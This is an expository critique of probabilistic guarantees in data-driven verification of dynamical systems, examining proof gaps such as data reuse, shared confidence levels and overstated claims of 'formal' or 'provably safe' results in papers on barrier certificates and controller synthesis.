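Xue and colleagues illustrate Theorem 4 with 125 starts and 207 times on a Van der Pol oscillator. They conclude that at least half of the starts stay within 0.38 of the formula for at least 70 percent of the time, with β₁ and β₂ both set to 10⁻¹⁰. Using separate times for each start would raise the 70 percent to 97 percent with the same number of measurements, though ξ would depend on the new data.

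Even the original data support nearly the same conclusion as the theorem. If we choose a fresh start before drawing the times, the result for runs chosen in advance applies to it, so the probability that it matches at all M times without being good is at most β₁. By Markov's inequality, the probability that such starts make up more than a share η of all starts is at most β₁/η. For η = 0.001, the conclusion becomes that at least 49.9 percent of starts are good, and the chance of misleading data rises from one in ten billion to about one in ten million. The flaw therefore matters little in this example but would matter a great deal if β₁ were 0.05.

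### A confidence level that the paper does divide

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, design controllers for systems with random disturbances. They divide the state space into regions, sample many disturbances, and count how often each action takes the system from one region to another. Each count gives an interval that contains the true transition probability with confidence 1 − β. A sound algorithm then searches for the controller with the best guaranteed chance of reaching a goal safely under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow.

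Wu and colleagues object in a footnote that the paper reuses β across several stages of inference, so the chance of at least one error could exceed β. This would be a serious fault in a model with many transitions.

But the paper's text, at least as it stood in August 2025, does add up the errors. Its Theorem 9 gives confidence 1 − β for a single interval. Corollary 10 then gives the confidence for the whole result as

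1 − β·|S|²·|Act|,

where |S| is the number of regions and |Act| the number of actions, so that |S|²·|Act| is the largest possible number of transitions. In the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues divide a total error of 0.05 among the T transitions that actually occur in the model.

If all the intervals are correct, the bound holds for every controller the algorithm could choose, so choosing after seeing the data does not invalidate it. The controller also relies on the same intervals at every time step, so β does not grow with the length of the run. The objection therefore does not apply to this version of the preprint. Wu and colleagues do not name the version they cite, so they may have read a different one.

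Dividing β among the intervals widens them, but not drastically. If a transition never occurs in 10,000 draws, the upper limit on its probability is 0.037 percent when its interval alone has β = 0.05, and 0.18 percent when a million intervals share the 0.05.

The paper contains two slips that could mislead a reader. First, it gives the error rate for each transition as β = 1 − 0.05/T, which would let almost every interval be wrong. The intended rate is β = 0.05/T, as the stated total confidence of 95 percent shows. Second, it says it under-approximates the goal, which would mean counting a region only if all of its points are in the goal, but the formula counts a region if any point is. A controller could then get credit for reaching the goal by entering a region that the goal barely touches. The two definitions agree if the edges of the goal follow the edges of the regions.

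### A bound for one function, applied to the luckiest one

The third objection concerns the barrier certificates that Salamati and colleagues compute from samples. Such certificates prove safety without computing reachable sets. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which the system has no randomness and the certificate is a function B that never increases along a trajectory. If B is at most some level η at every initial state and above η at every unsafe state, no trajectory can reach an unsafe state.

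Salamati and colleagues use a version for random systems. Here B is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most

(1 + c·H)/λ.

For λ = 100, c = 0.02 and H = 50, this is 2 percent. The reasoning resembles Markov's inequality.

If the system's equations and disturbances are unknown, nobody can calculate the average rise exactly. Salamati and colleagues therefore draw N states, let the system take one step from each of them n times, and average B over the results. A computer chooses the coefficients of B so that these averages meet the conditions with a margin δ to spare. To justify the margin, they use Chebyshev's inequality. If the value of B after one step has variance at most V, then

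Pr(the average of n draws is off by more than δ) ≤ V/(n·δ²).

They choose n so that the right-hand side is at most a number βₛ, and conclude that the computed B meets the true conditions at the sampled states with confidence 1 − βₛ.

The inequality holds for a function chosen before the data are drawn, but here the computer chooses B because its averages look good in the data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate functions, each equally likely to equal 1 or −1 after a step, independently of the others. Every true average is 0. For a single candidate and 100 draws, the chance of an error of 0.3 or more is at most 11 percent by Chebyshev's inequality. The actual chance of an average of −0.3 or below is 0.18 percent. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates has such an average is 83 percent, and a computer searching for low averages will pick one that does.

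Wu and colleagues write that this step "requires additional justification" and raise the same objection to two later papers by Salamati and Zamani. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection and derives bounds that cover a family of candidate certificates at once. One of these bounds uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. Because the method requires known equations of motion, it does not directly repair the earlier theorem.

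The same step has another gap, which Wu and colleagues do not mention. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of an inaccurate average at one state, but the conclusion requires accurate averages at all N sampled states. Even for a B fixed in advance, the union bound only limits the probability of an error at any state to N·βₛ. With 1,000 states and βₛ = 0.01, that limit is 10, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing the limit back down to βₛ with Chebyshev's inequality requires N times as many draws at each state.

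Both gaps look repairable because the certificates are polynomials. The average of a polynomial is a weighted sum of the averages of its terms, such as x and x². If these averages are accurate enough at every sampled state, so is the average of every polynomial with coefficients below a fixed limit, including the one the computer picks. Given limits on the variances of the terms, a union bound over the terms and states would complete the argument. The published sample sizes still lack a proof, but a guarantee of the same form should be possible with more draws.

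The rest of the argument does not depend on this step. A true barrier certificate still implies the safety bound, and a known Lipschitz constant can extend the conditions from the sampled states to all states. The paper also adds up its errors correctly, for a total confidence of 1 − 3β − βₛ.

But two of its practical suggestions would lower that figure. The paper allows users to estimate the Lipschitz constant from data with extreme-value theory, but it includes no term for the chance that the estimate is too low. It also suggests loosening a limit on the certificate's coefficients until the computer finds a solution, and each new attempt can add another chance of error.

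### The errors sorted by kind

The table places these cases beside others with similar faults. Several papers appear more than once because their proofs contain more than one gap.

| Kind of error | Where it occurs | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee for one random case becomes a guarantee for every case | *Bridging Dimensions*, PT-LiRPA | claim only the random case, or prove a bound for all cases |
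| A bound for a fixed choice covers a choice made from the data | Xue and colleagues' Theorem 4, Salamati and colleagues' use of Chebyshev's inequality, DryVR's fitted line | fresh data, or a bound for every possible choice |
| One β covers many statements | the regions in *Bridging Dimensions*, the N states in Salamati and colleagues' proof, PT-LiRPA's repeated sampling | divide β among the statements |
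| An estimate replaces a proven constant | CLEVER, Salamati and colleagues' optional estimate | prove the constant, or claim safety only for most cases |
| A share of one distribution becomes a share of another | Wu and colleagues' one-step guarantee, applied repeatedly over time | sample from the distribution that the claim concerns |

Repairing a guarantee by dividing β usually takes only moderately more data, but it takes much more when the guarantee uses Chebyshev's inequality. More samples alone cannot repair a guarantee that relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant.

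Using the same data twice can sometimes be valid, as the scenario approach shows. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends that approach to properties that played no part in the design. An engineer could tune a controller for one requirement and then bound its risk of failing another, without collecting test data. Both uses of the data are valid because a theorem accounts for how the design depends on the data. No such theorem supports Theorem 4 or the Chebyshev step.

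Experiments often fail to reveal these errors. Xue and colleagues checked their fitted formulas for three individual runs at about a million time points each, and every point was within the stated error. This shows that the formulas were good, but the team had used these runs for fitting, so the test could not expose a mistake about untried runs.

Careful critics of such guarantees have made similar mistakes. Xue and colleagues objected that an earlier method of learning discrepancy functions, used in DryVR, did not show how well trajectories obey the learned function. They then published Theorem 4, which Wu and colleagues had to correct. The paper with that correction also treats a share of the safe set's volume as the chance that a running system is in a good state.

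### The word "formal" above a theorem with ε and β

Some papers prove their theorems but describe the results in words that suggest more. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues has "formal verification" in its title, although conformal prediction by itself gives a guarantee for one random case. Nazeri and colleagues call their method "data-driven yet formal", but their abstract immediately explains that these are PAC guarantees, so only someone who reads just the title is likely to misunderstand them.

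Other phrases are harder to interpret. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), a follow-up to the paper by Nazeri and colleagues with several of the same authors, refers to "sound abstractions from observations". Observations can support a sound abstraction without qualification if there is no random noise and a Lipschitz constant is known. If the abstraction contains probabilities estimated from random draws, it is sound only when the estimates are accurate, so the phrase needs a confidence level. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a software tool for such abstractions, describes the field's goal as finding a controller with "guaranteed (and tight) bounds" on its probability of success, and lists "PAC guarantees" among its keywords. A PAC bound can be false if the data are misleading, so "guaranteed" has a weaker meaning here than in a sound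 calculation from a known model.

A paper can also state a guarantee precisely and then overstate it in the next sentence. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) aims to show, with confidence 1 − β, that a certificate fails on another sampled trajectory with probability at most ε. It then says that the certificate "will remain a valid certificate with probability at least" 1 − ε. Because a standard barrier certificate has to work for every trajectory, readers could take this to mean that all trajectories are safe with probability at least 1 − ε, but the formula covers only one new trajectory.

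Samari and colleagues make the case for using "formal" broadly. They sort data-driven guarantees by whether they rest on statistics, Lipschitz constants, or structural knowledge of the system, and they count all three kinds as formal. They note that verifying a random system means calculating or bounding the probability that it meets its specification. On this view, "formal" describes the reasoning, and a theorem about probabilities can have as complete a proof as any other. Banning the word for probabilistic guarantees would also exclude the long-established verification of random systems with known models.

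This defense is right about the theorems, but ε and β are not the same kind of probability as a drone's risk from the wind. Suppose a sound tool proves from a known model that a drone survives random gusts with probability at least 95 percent. The gusts may still destroy the drone, but the bound is true whenever the model is correct. If a team instead estimates the same figure from samples with β = 0.05, the bound itself may be false. The theorem about the procedure is formal in both cases, but only the tool's conclusion about the drone is sound. The sampled result can therefore be called "a formal guarantee with 95 percent confidence" but not "provably safe."

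The broad use of the word also makes it easy to attribute a benefit of sound verification to sampled results. According to the survey, formal methods "eliminate the need for costly, exhaustive, and potentially unsuccessful post hoc validation" because they are sound. But when a guarantee is based on samples, validation on fresh data is often the simplest way to fill a gap in the proof.

The abstract of the 2026 paper by Wu, Wagner and colleagues gives the necessary numbers in one sentence, which states that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the sampled disturbances, an accepted system stays safe over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. That sentence omits a detail from the formal problem statement, where the confidence applies to each starting state separately. The definition therefore does not guarantee that a single set of samples will give correct bounds for all starting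 states at once.
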